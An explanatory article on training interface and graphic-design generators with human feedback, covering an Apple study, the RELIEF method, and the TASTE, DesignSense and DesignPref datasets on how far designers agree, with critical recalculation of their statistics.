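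With so few pairs, a model with many adjustable parameters would memorise them, so the researchers trained only the last layer of the network. The top-eight filter had also left few bad screens in the designers' data, but the reward model would have to score all 32 candidates. To compensate, the researchers drew about half of the training pairs from the full range of candidates and used UIClip's score to pick the winners. Each reward model thus combined some designers' judgement with much of what UIClip had already learned.

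### Training the code generator

The generator wrote 32 screens for each of about 11,600 new descriptions, nearly 400,000 in all. A browser rendered them, and the reward model scored the screenshots. For each description, the highest-scoring screen became the chosen output and a random one of the others the rejected output. The generator then learned from these pairs through odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a 2024 method that minimises

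−ln P(chosen) + ln(1 + odds(rejected) / odds(chosen))

P is the geometric mean of the probabilities the generator gives to successive pieces of the code, which keeps long and short screens comparable, and the odds are P / (1 − P). The first term trains the generator to imitate the chosen code, while the second trains it to give the chosen output higher odds than the other. This second term is 0.69 when the two outputs have equal odds and falls to 0.29 when the chosen output's odds are three times as high. Unlike direct preference optimisation, ORPO needs no frozen copy of the original generator.

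This method loses much of what the designers contributed. The reward model receives only two screenshots and a label, so the wording of the designers' comments is left out. The generator isn't trained on the designers' edited screens, because those are images and it learns from code. Instead, it learns from the best of its own 32 attempts, as ranked by a reward model trained on the edits, so a designer's fix can become a training example only if it appears in one of those attempts.

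The same setup makes reward hacking less likely, because the generator trains in one pass over a fixed set of screens. No new screens are scored, as in direct preference optimisation.

### Two rounds of blind comparisons

In the first evaluation, six experts from the research team compared outputs from six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 210 new descriptions. The versions were the original model, one trained on plain UIClip's scores, and four trained on scores from reward models, each fitted to one kind of feedback. The experts saw two screenshots at a time, without knowing which versions had made them, and chose the better design. The researchers turned these choices into ratings with the method Arena uses.

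The version trained on sketches came first, and the one trained on edits also beat the original. Comments brought little or no benefit, and the version trained on rankings came last, below the generator with no design training. Training on plain UIClip improved the generator, mainly by helping it avoid crude errors such as overlapping text. Training on the 1,063 rankings therefore seems to have produced worse results than using no designer feedback, even though each ranking recorded a professional's opinion.

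The evaluation was small, with 405 comparisons, or 27 for each of the 15 possible pairings. If two versions split their 27 comparisons about evenly, the 95% margin of error is 19 percentage points. Over all 135 comparisons involving one version, it is still about eight points. A test of this size can reveal large differences between versions, but the exact order of those with similar ratings is uncertain.

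The second evaluation tested whether the sketches would help generators whose screens the designers had never seen. The same sketch-trained reward model improved both a much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, with three billion parameters, and the newer Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion. The original generator also belongs to the Qwen family, so generators from other companies might benefit less, although the researchers found that the three models' screens looked quite different.

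After training with the sketch-based reward model, Qwen3-Coder came first overall, ahead of GPT-5, OpenAI's general model of August 2025. This is impressive for a reward model that relied on 181 sketched screens. But even before any design training, Qwen3-Coder beat the sketch-trained Qwen2.5-Coder, which is about the same size. One generation of general progress therefore improved results more than the designers' sketches did, though the sketches then improved the newer model further. The result can't be extended to models later than GPT-5.

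Some features of the test may have favoured the trained generators. Their training had used the same prompt format that all the models received in the test. Each model's output was limited to 4,096 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, so GPT-5 had less room for code if its reasoning counted towards the limit. The judges belonged to the team that had designed the training. They didn't know which model had made each screen, but people who have seen many screens from one generator may recognise its style. Independent designers or ordinary app users would have been more convincing judges.

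They also saw only the first screenful of each page, so a broken form further down would not have counted against the page.

### Fewer, better judgements

The researchers think sketches beat edits because there were almost three times as many, which made up for their less reliable labels. A rough calculation supports this. If each agreement rate holds for the whole collection, the number of pairs on which the team would agree with the label, minus the number on which it would disagree, is 49 for sketches, 33 for edits, 22 for comments and −17 for rankings. The trained generators finished in the same order.

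The calculation is fragile, however, because it multiplies any error in the agreement rate for rankings by more than a thousand. If the team had agreed with the rankings 52.3% of the time instead of 49.2%, a difference well within the margin of error, rankings would have matched sketches. Rankings take so little time that they need only be slightly better than chance to be worth collecting, at least if their errors are random. But in this study they may not have been better than chance.

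Votes can still be useful. Arena's researchers got most of their benefit from the first 100,000 votes, but that is about a hundred times as many as the Apple designers cast, and the images often differed far more than two filtered app screens do. It seems better to have experts point out what is wrong when only three hours of their time is available and the candidates are similar in quality. Votes make more sense when millions of users cast them for free.

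Researchers collecting interface data have faced the same choice before. *WebUI-95* (Calò and De Russis, 2026) describes how they began with small synthetic datasets, which had clean code but little variety in design, and then scraped the web to get more data.

When the researchers asked the designers what other feedback they used at work, many mentioned usability studies, in which people try to complete a task with the product. Static mock-ups can't be tested this way, because features such as a search box don't work without JavaScript.

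### Learning from people who use the interface

In October 2026, Li, Ge and colleagues published *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, which introduces RELIEF, a method that starts from use of the interface. The team included the lead researcher of the Apple study, by then at Purdue University. They had two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling-Small, each build working imitations of 100 real websites, with searches, filters and shopping carts. The prompt required plausible wrong answers in the data, so that every task would involve searching and comparing.

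The method then works as follows:

1. A person carries out an assigned task on a website while a browser extension records the screen. Twenty-four people aged 19 to 31 produced 355 usable recordings, about seven and a half hours in total.
2. Gemini 3.8, a model that can process video, lists the usability problems in each recording, with the moments at which they appear.
3. A coding agent, a model that can read and change files, repairs the website with the smallest changes that address those problems.
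4. A program goes back to the log of steps by which the generator first wrote the website. It traces each changed line to the step that last wrote it and corrects that step, so that replaying the log produces the repaired site.
5. The generator trains on the corrected log, as if it had written the better version from the start.

This method trains the generator directly on the repaired code, without a reward model. The generator can therefore learn a fix it had never produced, which the Apple method didn't allow. The corrected log is slightly artificial, though, because it keeps the generator's original reasoning, which may no longer fit the repaired code.

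Li and colleagues compared the recordings with three other sources of criticism. The participants reviewed their own recordings and wrote comments, a computer-use agent attempted tasks by looking at the screen and clicking, and a coding agent read the source code without running it. The researchers trained a separate version of each generator on the repairs from each source, then had every version build 14 new websites. Another computer-use agent attempted 184 tasks on those websites.

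| Source of criticism | Tasks completed, Inkling-Small | Tasks completed, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Recordings of people | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| An agent's attempts | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| People's written comments | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Reading the code | 71.7% | 83.2% |

Recordings helped both generators the most, by 11 tasks for one and 13 for the other, out of 184. Each version of a generator built each of the 14 websites once, and each site had about 13 tasks, so a single site that happened to come out well or badly could account for a gain of that size. Training on the recordings also made Qwen's code slightly less reliable on the first attempt, when nine of its 14 sites passed basic checks, compared with 11 before training. The researchers allowed up to three retries.

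Six annotators then used pairs of the new websites and chose the one that better supported the task. The version trained on recordings had the highest rating in both model families, at 1023 against 997 for the original Inkling-Small and 1014 against 1007 for the original Qwen. Converted to win rates in the usual way, these ratings mean it would be expected to win about 54% and 51% of comparisons with the originals. Each version took part in only 80 comparisons, and one comparison moves a rating by at most four points, so the ratings were unlikely to move far apart and may understate the differences. The confidence intervals overlap, and Li and colleagues don't claim to have established a ranking.

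Finding more problems again didn't guarantee better training. The coding agent found about 15 problems per website, while the recordings revealed three or four. On existing websites, repairs based on reading the code raised task completion at least as much as repairs from any other source, but generators trained on those repairs produced the worst results of the four. Many of the problems may have been worth fixing on one site but not worth teaching a generator to avoid in general. The sources differed in both the number and the kind of criticisms, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

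### What use reveals

About 47% of the problems found in the recordings concerned search results, filters and sorting, where an interface has to respond to what someone has just done. A screenshot can show that a filter is legible and well placed, but not whether it changes the results or whether users can tell that it has. In the sample problem in the researchers' repair prompt, for example, a participant clicks the search button twice because nothing on the page indicates that the search has run.

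People don't report everything that troubles them. The participants wrote 341 comments on their recordings, roughly one each, while Gemini listed 585 problems in the same videos. Someone who hesitates over a menu for five seconds before finding the right item may not think it worth mentioning. But Gemini has to infer difficulty from the hesitation, and people may also pause to read or answer the phone.

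It is less certain that the users have to be human. In the final tests, an agent completed only four fewer tasks on interfaces from generators trained on an agent's attempts than on those from generators trained on recordings of people in one model family, and two fewer in the other. But agents can complete tasks that people can't, and fail at tasks that people find easy. Annotators rated the agent-trained versions lower than those trained on recordings, and for Qwen, lower than the original model. This suggests that people's difficulties provide extra information, but the numbers are too small to settle this.

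Recordings of people using a website also give little evidence about how good it looks. The annotators chose the website that better supported a task, and a participant can book a flight without trouble whether the page is attractive or drab. Recordings can show that an attractive screen doesn't work, but to choose between two screens that both work, a developer still has to ask someone with an opinion about design.

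## The TASTE dataset: how far professional designers agree

Professional designers often disagree about which of two designs is better, and a developer who trains on their opinions needs to know why. Some disagreement may come from careless votes, which teach a model nothing, and some from real differences in taste, which may call for more than one model. In May 2026, researchers at Lica World, which builds design datasets, and Contra, a hiring platform for creative professionals, published *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset with tests for separating these explanations. Ten designers ranked AI-generated posters, flyers, logos and other graphics on nine criteria. They agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

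### Two panels of five

Contra recruited the designers from its own network. They lived in eight countries, had four to ten years of experience, and had either taken part in Contra's earlier studies or passed its screening. Their pay averaged about $90 an hour.

The researchers split the designers into two panels. One panel received prompts that gave a design's purpose and style, and judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other received prompts that gave the purpose and a literal description of the layout. It judged overall preference and whether the colours, arrangement and text matched the description. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, 720 in all, so nobody judged both the colour and the type of the same poster.

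FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite each generated one image per prompt. The designers saw the images two at a time, under code names, and had to pick one, with no ties allowed. Each designer's six choices for a prompt gave a ranking of the four images. The designers made 21,600 choices in about 145 hours of paid work. That allows at most 24 seconds per choice on average, about twice what Apple's designers spent comparing two screens.

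Contra has a commercial interest in the result. On its sales page, *Creative Human Data*, Contra Labs offers AI developers access to creative experts who can tune a model for "style, tone, and taste". Contra benefits if designers' judgements are learnable and existing models lack them, and Zhu and colleagues report both. They have released the rankings and their code, so other researchers can check the figures.

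### Three tests of agreement

If five designers split three to two on most pairs of posters, they might be choosing almost at random, or they might share a taste so weak that individual differences often outweigh it. They might also fall into groups with opposing tastes, with some preferring white space and others preferring crowded, colourful pages. Zhu and colleagues used three measures to distinguish these cases.

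The first measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, averaged over the ten pairings of designers on a panel. The share of image pairs on which two designers agree is (1 + tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.2 means that they agree on 60% of pairs.

The designers were also unanimous much more often than five people tossing coins would be.

| Vote on a pair of images | Expected from coin tossing | Found in TASTE |
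|---|---|---|
| Five to nil | 6.3% | 17.3% |
| Four to one | 31.3% | 36.1% |
| Three to two | 62.5% | 46.6% |

On average, 74.1% of the panel sided with the majority. Zhu and colleagues give the chance level for this figure as 62.5%, but that is the probability that five people voting at random would split three to two. Recalculating the average majority under random voting from the probabilities in the study's appendix gives 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.0625 × 1, or 68.75%. This correction cuts the designers' lead over chance from 11.6 percentage points to 5.4. It shouldn't affect the significance tests, which compared the full spread of votes with the correct probabilities.

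The third measure is how often majority preferences form a circle. If three designers rank three posters in the orders PQR, QRP and RPQ, two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so the group has no favourite even though each designer is consistent. If five people rank four images at random, about 21% of prompts will contain such a circle. Shared taste makes circles rarer because people tend to rank the images in the same order. Zhu and colleagues argue that rival camps would make circles more common than they would be by chance.

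| Ranking | Mean tau | Same verdict from two raters | Circular majorities per 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% | 11 |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% | 6 |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% | 7 |
| Colours match the description | 0.144 | 57% | 9 |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% | 10 |
| Overall preference, style prompts | 0.159 | 58% | 12 |
| Overall preference, layout prompts | 0.163 | 58% | 12 |
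| Arrangement matches the description | 0.182 | 59% | 12 |
| Text matches the description | 0.224 | 61% | 5 |
| *Sushi* | 0.144 | 57% | 9 |
| *Films* | 0.216 | 61% | 12 |
| *Photo-style images* | 0.302 | 65% | 5 |
| *Random ranking* | 0 | 50% | 17 |

The designers agreed with each other more than random rankings would on every criterion. They agreed most about whether an image had the right text, which text-recognition software could largely check, and least about colour harmony. The order of the criteria in between is uncertain, because 80 prompts leave a margin of error of at least 0.03 on each tau. The two panels had almost the same tau for overall preference, so the higher agreement on text is probably not due to one panel being more like-minded.

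### How designers compare with sushi eaters

The last four rows of the table are for comparison with the designers' agreement. Zhu and colleagues used about 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and ratings of the 100 most frequently rated films on the MovieLens site. The photo-style images come from the test data for HPSv2, the preference score that later led image generators to produce garish colours. The researchers repeatedly drew four items and five raters from each collection to make the figures comparable.

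The TASTE paper concludes that designers agree about graphic design roughly as often as people agree about films. But the average tau over the nine criteria is 0.152, which is closer to the level of agreement about sushi. Only the judgements about correct text reached the level for films, and no criterion reached the level for photo-style images.

These results don't show that graphic design is inherently more a matter of taste than photography, because agreement depends on how different the compared items are. Almost everyone will rank a competent poster above a broken one, so adding one bad generator to the four would have raised every tau. Zhu and colleagues recognised this problem and limited the photo-style comparison to its four best generators, but nobody knows whether those four differed from one another as much as the four in TASTE did.

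The lack of a tie option also lowers agreement. If two flyers both spell the venue correctly, a designer who has to say which has the more accurate text can only guess or judge by something else. Two designers may then choose differently even though both think the text is equally accurate. This may explain why agreement was only 61% even on a criterion with something close to a right answer.

### Whether five designers can reveal rival camps

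Circular majorities appeared on 84 of the 720 prompts, against about 152 expected by chance. No criterion had more than chance would predict, and four had significantly fewer. Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that the designers had a weak shared taste plus individual noise, and they rule out rival camps. They advise developers to fit a single model to the pooled votes.

But two rival camps can also push the number of circles below chance, just as a weak shared taste does, because a circle requires at least three different rankings. Suppose three designers on a panel love white space, two love crowded pages, and the members of each camp always give the same ranking. The three outvote the two on every pair, so the majority follows their ranking and no circle can occur.

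The average tau of 0.152 in TASTE could also come from a panel divided into two camps. If five designers split three to two, four of the ten pairs are within a camp and six are mixed. A tau of 0.38 for each pair within a camp and zero for each mixed pair would average 0.152.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated tau for each pair of designers, which is a better way to look for camps. They report one dissenter on each panel. On the panel that judged style, the same designer was in the least-agreeing pair on all five criteria. If those pairs had been drawn at random, the chance of some designer appearing in all five would be about 5%. On the other panel, one designer was in the least-agreeing pair on three of the four criteria, but random draws would produce at least that much repetition about 75% of the time. The study doesn't give these probabilities. They provide some evidence of a real dissenter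 on the style panel, but little evidence of one on the other panel.

A panel of five can't show whether a dissenter is careless or has a taste that many other designers share. If a quarter of all designers shared some minority taste, a panel of five would include at most one of them 63% of the time. The tests can reject the idea that the designers chose at random, but to rule out groups with distinct tastes, researchers would need dozens of designers to rank the same images.

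### Noise or private taste

The word "noise" in the conclusion is also doubtful. Zhu and colleagues use it for everything that the shared taste doesn't explain. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on TASTE, argue instead from very similar data that disagreement among professionals reflects real differences in taste. They had 28 creative professionals from Contra's network judge AI-generated advertisements, brand images, videos, landing pages and desktop apps. One reviewer called an advertisement "editorial and stylish", while another thought the same image looked cheap.

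Agreement also depended on what the reviewers were comparing. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and would average 0.2 for five people ranking at random. For landing pages, W was 0.484 at the first stage, when one output was the clear favourite. It fell to 0.293 at the next stage and was 0.333 at the last, by which time all four models were producing acceptable pages and the reviewers increasingly explained their choices by personal preference. For advertisements, W rose from 0.345 to 0.549 as the reviewers turned to things they could check, such as whether the type was legible. The researchers conclude that models should be reliable where professionals agree and easy to steer where they don't.

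A designer can explain a choice that she would reverse next week, so explanations are only suggestive evidence of taste. Asking everyone twice separates taste from noise more directly. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women, mostly psychology students, rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. For the paintings, the average correlation between two women's ratings was only about 0.2, while the average correlation between a woman's own ratings in the two sessions was 0.71. The women's ratings of the paintings therefore differed mainly because of stable differences in taste.

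The second session let the researchers divide the variation in ratings into three parts: shared taste (some pictures scored higher with everyone), private taste (some scored higher with particular people both times), and week-to-week error. Private taste accounted for about 75% of the stable variation for paintings and 40% for faces. With only one session, the researchers could not have separated private taste from week-to-week error.

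A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a tau of about 0.13, so designers agreed about AI-generated graphics roughly as weakly as students agreed about abstract art. If each designer's judgements are also consistent over time, much of what Zhu and colleagues call noise is stable preference. They don't describe asking designers to judge the same graphics again, so their data can't show whether this is the case.

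Zhu and colleagues found no contradictions, such as preferring P to Q, Q to R and R to P, in any individual designer's choices across 3,600 sets. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the six choices would produce a contradiction on 62.5% of prompts. This difference points towards preference rather than chance. Either the designers were very consistent within a sitting, or the interface, which they used until their ranking was "settled", prevented contradictions.

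The same designers disagreed about more factual matters too. On 160 of the prompts, they marked whether each image contained things the prompt hadn't called for. One designer found major faults of this kind in 3% of images and another in 26%. The gap seems to reflect different thresholds for a major fault more than different tastes, and clearer instructions might narrow it.

### Automatic judges that choose by position

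Zhu and colleagues next tested whether existing models could predict the designers' majority choice. They tried three scoring models, HPSv2.1, PickScore and LAION's aesthetic predictor, and six open-weight vision-language models prompted as judges. Averaged over the nine criteria, agreement with the majority ranged from 49.9% of pairs for LAION's predictor to 54.3% for HPSv2.1. Guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error is about 1.5 points, so HPSv2.1 did slightly better than chance and LAION's predictor did no better.

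Their averages include some uneven results. LAION's predictor, which isn't given the prompt, matched the designers on 56.4% of pairs for mood but only 41.1% for correct text, which is worse than chance. The other two scoring models were given only the paragraph about the design's purpose, so they had little basis for judging whether the image matched a detailed description.

The vision-language models had the full brief and a short explanation of the criterion, but they showed position bias, a tendency to choose whichever image comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. To detect it, the researchers showed every pair twice, once in each order. A model that chose "image A" both times was choosing by position, so they counted the result as a tie and gave it half a point.

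| Judge model | Pairs decided by position | Agreement with designers on the remaining pairs | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 77.5% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 67.9% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 46.3% | 56.7% | 53.6% |

The smallest model chose by position in 77.5% of pairs, where its expected score is 0.5, and was right on 63% of the rest. Its overall score is therefore roughly 0.775 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.63, or 0.53. The largest model chose by position far less often but was right less often on the remaining pairs, so its overall score was about the same. Position bias was strongest on the more abstract criteria. The smallest model chose by position in 90% of pairs when asked about colour harmony, and in 53% when asked for an overall preference.

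Zhu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off, in which the more biased models are more perceptive when they do decide on content. A simpler explanation is that these models decide only the easy pairs on content, because a model with a strong bias towards image A will choose the other image only when it is obviously better. A less biased model also decides harder pairs on content, and gets more of them wrong. The researchers could test the two explanations by comparing the models on the same set of pairs.

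Training can reduce position bias. *VisionQ* (2026) describes a small judge model trained on each question with the options in every rotated order. Its accuracy rose by 10.6 points and its bias towards the last option fell. Those questions compared the outputs of computer-vision methods, so the gain may not carry over to posters. Removing the bias also doesn't make a judge better at predicting designers' preferences. A model that can't predict which of two colour schemes a designer would prefer will score 50% whether it always picks the first or picks at random.

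### A small model and its ceiling

Zhu and colleagues also used the rankings to train a small network for each criterion, on top of an existing network that turns text and images into embeddings, which they left unchanged. This model matched the designers' majority on 58.3% of pairs when it scored each image separately, as most reward models do, and on 61.1% when it compared the two images directly. A comparison can use facts that a separate score can't, such as that only one of the images has legible text. But it doesn't produce a score for a single image, so training a generator on it requires something like win rates.

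The researchers compare this result with a "ceiling" of 74.1%, which they describe as one designer's accuracy in predicting the majority vote of the other four. By that measure, the model has captured about half of what can be learned. But their formula divides the size of the majority by five, so it includes each designer's own vote in the majority she is supposed to predict. In a three-to-two vote, the formula counts the three designers in the majority as correct, although for each of them the other four votes are tied.

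Leaving out the designer's own vote, and counting a tie as half, changes the three-to-two row:

| Vote on a pair | Share of pairs | Accuracy with own vote counted | Accuracy with own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to nil | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four to one | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Three to two | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average in TASTE | | 0.741 | 0.602 |
| Average for coin tossers | | 0.688 | 0.500 |

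In the last column, a three-to-two vote gives half a point to each of the three designers in the majority and nothing to the other two, which averages 0.3. The figure of 0.602 is a recalculation from the published vote shares, and Zhu and colleagues don't report it. It is the better measure because, as the bottom row shows, five people tossing coins would appear to predict one another 69% of the time under the original formula. Psychologists who study taste take the same precaution. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* measures shared taste by comparing each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. This measure is 0.85 for faces, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks.

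With the correction, the small model's 61.1% is about as good as a single designer's 60%, whereas the original comparison put the model 13 points behind. The two figures are still not quite comparable. The model had to predict the majority of all five designers, which is a steadier target than the majority of four, so a sixth designer given the same task would probably score a point or two above 60%. The model's score also comes from the validation set that the researchers used to choose between versions, which tends to inflate the score. And a single designer's accuracy isn't really an upper limit, because a model that learned the panel's average taste could score higher than any one of its members.

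By this measure, the gap between existing systems and designers is also much smaller than the original ceiling suggested. HPSv2.1 is 4.3 points above chance at predicting designers' choices, and a designer predicting the others' choices is about 10 points above chance. HPSv2.1 therefore still has less than half of a designer's advantage over chance.

The small model may not have learned design principles. The same four generators made every set of images, so it could do better than chance by recognising the look of the generator that designers usually preferred. Testing it on images from a fifth generator would show how much it depends on recognising generators. It also matched the panel on only 65.3% of the pairs on which all five designers agreed, though a sixth designer might sometimes have disagreed with them too.

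### DesignSense and the option to reject both

A different dataset avoids forcing people to choose between two equally good or equally bad designs. *DesignSense* (Gopal, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an Adobe study published in February, collected judgements on 10,235 pairs of layouts. Both layouts in a pair contain the same words and pictures in different arrangements, so the choice depends only on placement and size. For each pair, a person answered that the left layout was better, the right one was better, both were good or both were bad.

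The layouts began as templates from an online design tool. A layout generator rearranged their elements, often on a canvas stretched to twice its length or turned on its side. GPT-4o discarded versions with overlapping or overflowing elements, and OpenAI's o3 model then tidied the rest. Even so, people labelled many pairs "both bad".

About 80% of the labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the researchers supplied the rest. In a trial with five annotators and about 100 pairs, annotators chose the same one of the four answers 56% of the time. They agreed 81% of the time on the simpler question of left or right, compared with about 58% among TASTE's designers. This difference doesn't show that crowdworkers have more consistent taste, because the researchers chose pairs of layouts that looked as different as possible. The 81% may also exclude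 pairs that someone called equal, which would be the hardest ones.

Gopal and colleagues fine-tuned an open vision-language model with eight billion parameters to predict the four labels. They also trained it on templates that they had spoiled by shifting or resizing most of the elements and then labelled as bad.

| Judge | All four answers | Left or right only |
|---|---|---|
| DesignSense model | 51.9% | 73.2% |
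| o3, with examples | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5, with examples and extended reasoning | 38.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% | 67.0% |
| HPSv3 | – | 60.2% |
| PickScore | – | 46.1% |

The commercial models of 2025 were almost as good as the specialised one at choosing the better of two layouts. They did much worse when they also had to recognise that both layouts were good or both were bad. If a developer uses such a judge for training, it will keep picking a winner between two layouts that no designer would use. TASTE's researchers tested no commercial models, so their results with small open models may understate what judge models can do.

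The DesignSense model also slightly improved a layout generator. Using it as the judge during training raised the generator's win rate from 15.5% to 18.4% when GPT-5 compared the results, and from 14.3% to 18.0% when GPT-4o did. In a separate experiment, the generator made ten layouts for each request and the DesignSense model picked the best, which raised the win rate against the original templates from 16.6% to 20.2%. This method requires no further training, but the generator has to make ten times as many layouts for every request.

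GPT-5 alone judged both improvements, and it matched people's four-way labels less than 40% of the time in the same study. A gain of three or four points by its judgement is therefore weak evidence that people would notice any difference. Even the improved generator won only about a fifth of its comparisons.

### Buying expert judgement

Several companies now sell the kind of judgement that TASTE records. According to Fast Company Middle East, Contra Labs pays designers, writers and video editors about $50 to $250 an hour to assess AI outputs. Surge, which supplies human feedback to leading AI developers, hires poets and other published writers to compare pairs of poems. A newer company, Taste Labs, has raised $18.5 million. Newmoney's profile of its chief executive, *Thais Castello Branco*, reports that the company has about 1,000 paid "Tastemakers" and revenue in the tens of millions of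 dollars. Taste Labs breaks visual design into components such as typography, colour, motion and proportion, and trains models to assess them.

Sellers of human judgement disagree about whether a model can have taste. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, expects models with taste "very soon" and regards taste as a set of patterns that a model can learn. Ben Huffman, who runs Contra and is one of TASTE's authors, doesn't believe anyone can give a model taste. He thinks designers' preferences can improve its outputs, but that people will have to keep supplying them. Both positions suit a company that charges for human judgement, since customers have a reason to buy it if it can give a model taste, and a reason to keep buying it if models will always need more.

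Nick Heiner, who leads Surge's work on training environments, describes how many decisions shape the data before any model is trained on it. The people who run the data collection choose which experts to hire, write their instructions, and decide whether they see layouts side by side or in a carousel. They also decide whose choices count for more. A second group of experts may review the first, and the company may demote people whose reviews it considers poor. In Heiner's view, the resulting data reflects the taste of the people who run the collection as well as that of the experts.

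When training their small model, the TASTE researchers gave more weight to pairs on which the panel agreed. They suggest that developers could reweight the votes of the designers who agreed least with their colleagues. Giving less weight to the dissenter on the style panel would improve the data if she was careless, but if she had a different and consistent taste, it would reduce the influence of the only panel member who had it.

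## The DesignPref dataset: training on one designer's taste

A developer can fit a separate model to a dissenting designer's choices instead of giving her less weight. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) tested this on mobile app screens. Twenty designers each judged the same 600 pairs of screens, making 12,000 comparisons in all. The dataset records who made each choice. A model trained on some of one designer's choices predicted the rest slightly better than a model trained on everyone's.

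### Twenty people, the same 600 pairs

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, wrote the code for 400 screens, four for each of 100 descriptions. The designers saw two screens at a time and chose one of four answers: A much better, A better, B better or B much better. If both screens were flawed, they had to pick the one they would rather start from if they had to fix it.

In DesignPref, two designers comparing the same pair of screens chose the same one 62.4% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

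Peng and colleagues also report a disagreement rate of at least 96% on 28.5% of the pairs of designs. This presumably means 96% of the maximum possible disagreement, which corresponds to the 20 designers splitting 12 to 8 or closer. It can't mean that 96% of the possible pairs of designers disagreed, because even a ten–ten split produces only 53%. If the designers had chosen at random, they would have split that closely on 74% of the pairs of designs, so they had a clear favourite far more often than chance would produce.

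The designers agreed most about forms (72%) and least about login screens, terms pages, cameras and media players (54–57%). They agreed even less about how much better the preferred design was, partly because they used the scale differently. One designer chose one of the two milder answers 6% of the time, and another did so 99.5% of the time.

The raters' expertise is uncertain. The 2025 paper describes them as designers with at least a year of professional experience. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reports the same agreement figures but describes raters ranging from students who had taken one introductory course to people whose jobs included design tasks. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect differences in training.

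### Why they disagreed

Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on the 106 most evenly split pairs. GPT-5 sorted their 1,378 explanations into themes. The designers mostly looked at the same things, such as readability, colour and how easy the main button was to find, but they wanted different things from them:

- Some preferred a calm screen with a few options, while others wanted more information in one view.
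- Some found light, neutral colours trustworthy, while others found dark or saturated ones more premium.
- Some liked large photographs and illustrations. Others considered them a distraction from the task.
- Some wanted one obvious button, while others thought such screens underpowered and wanted more features in view.

They also weighted these concerns differently. For example, two designers might both like images, but one might care more about readability and the other about polish.

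Some evidence suggests that these preferences are stable. The designers could revise their choices while explaining them, and they left 92.7% unchanged. But they could see their earlier answers, so they may have been defending them. Peng and colleagues also split the design requests into random halves and compared each person's explanations between the halves. The correlation was 0.92 for emphasis on readability over polish and 0.84 for simplicity over completeness. It was lower for imagery (0.68) and for light or dark themes (0.53), where fewer people had written enough to compare. People therefore explain their choices in consistent terms, but the choices themselves could be less consistent.

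### Fitting a judge to one designer

The researchers fitted judges to individual designers in two ways. The first was to fine-tune UIClip, the interface scorer that Apple's study also used. They trained the last layer of a separate copy for each designer on 360 of that designer's comparisons, keeping 120 for choosing settings and 120 for the final test. They used the same kind of hinge loss as Apple's researchers, but made the margin 10% larger when the designer had answered "much better", so the model had to score those two screens further apart.

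The second way, retrieval, requires no training. For each new pair, a program finds the eight past comparisons with the most similar descriptions and screens. It puts them and the designer's answers into the prompt of a general vision-language model, which predicts her choice.

Each method had a pooled version. The pooled UIClip learned from all 20 designers' individual labels, including those that disagreed with the majority on a pair, and pooled retrieval used the average of the 20 answers. The abstract, however, describes the comparison as one with majority voting.

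| Judge | Whose choices it used | Amount of data | Correct predictions of a designer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIClip | Nobody's | None | 55.1% |
| UIClip | The designer's own | 360 labels | 60.2% |
| UIClip | A random sample from all 20 | 360 labels | 56.7% |
| UIClip | All 20 designers' | 7,200 labels | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | Nobody's | None | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | The designer's own | 8 examples per prediction | 58.9% |
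| GPT-5 | The average of all 20 | 8 examples per prediction | 57.6% |

The personal version of UIClip beat the pooled one by 2.7 points with a twentieth of the labels. But the pooled version's 7,200 labels are 20 opinions on each of the same 360 pairs, so it was trained on no more screens than the personal one. It might have done better with one opinion on each of 7,200 different pairs. The gap is also only about 65 of the 2,400 test choices, which cover 120 pairs of screens.

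Both judges fall well short of what a pooled judge could achieve. The published figures imply that the designers sided with the majority on about 70% of pairs, so a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual designer about that often without using any data about that designer. The pooled judge was right 57.5% of the time, which suggests it had learned only part of what the designers had in common. A better pooled judge could therefore outperform the personal ones.

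### Learning a taste from eight comparisons

Few clients would judge hundreds of pairs before getting a design. The method that Peng and colleagues published in 2026 asks a new person for eight comparisons, which take two or three minutes, and treats the person as a mixture of the earlier raters:

1. Every earlier rater starts with the same weight.
2. A program chooses the pair whose answer should reveal most about which raters the newcomer resembles. A pair on which all the raters agreed would reveal nothing, while one that divided them could reveal a lot.
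3. After the newcomer answers, the program multiplies each rater's weight by the probability that this rater would have given the same answer. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.
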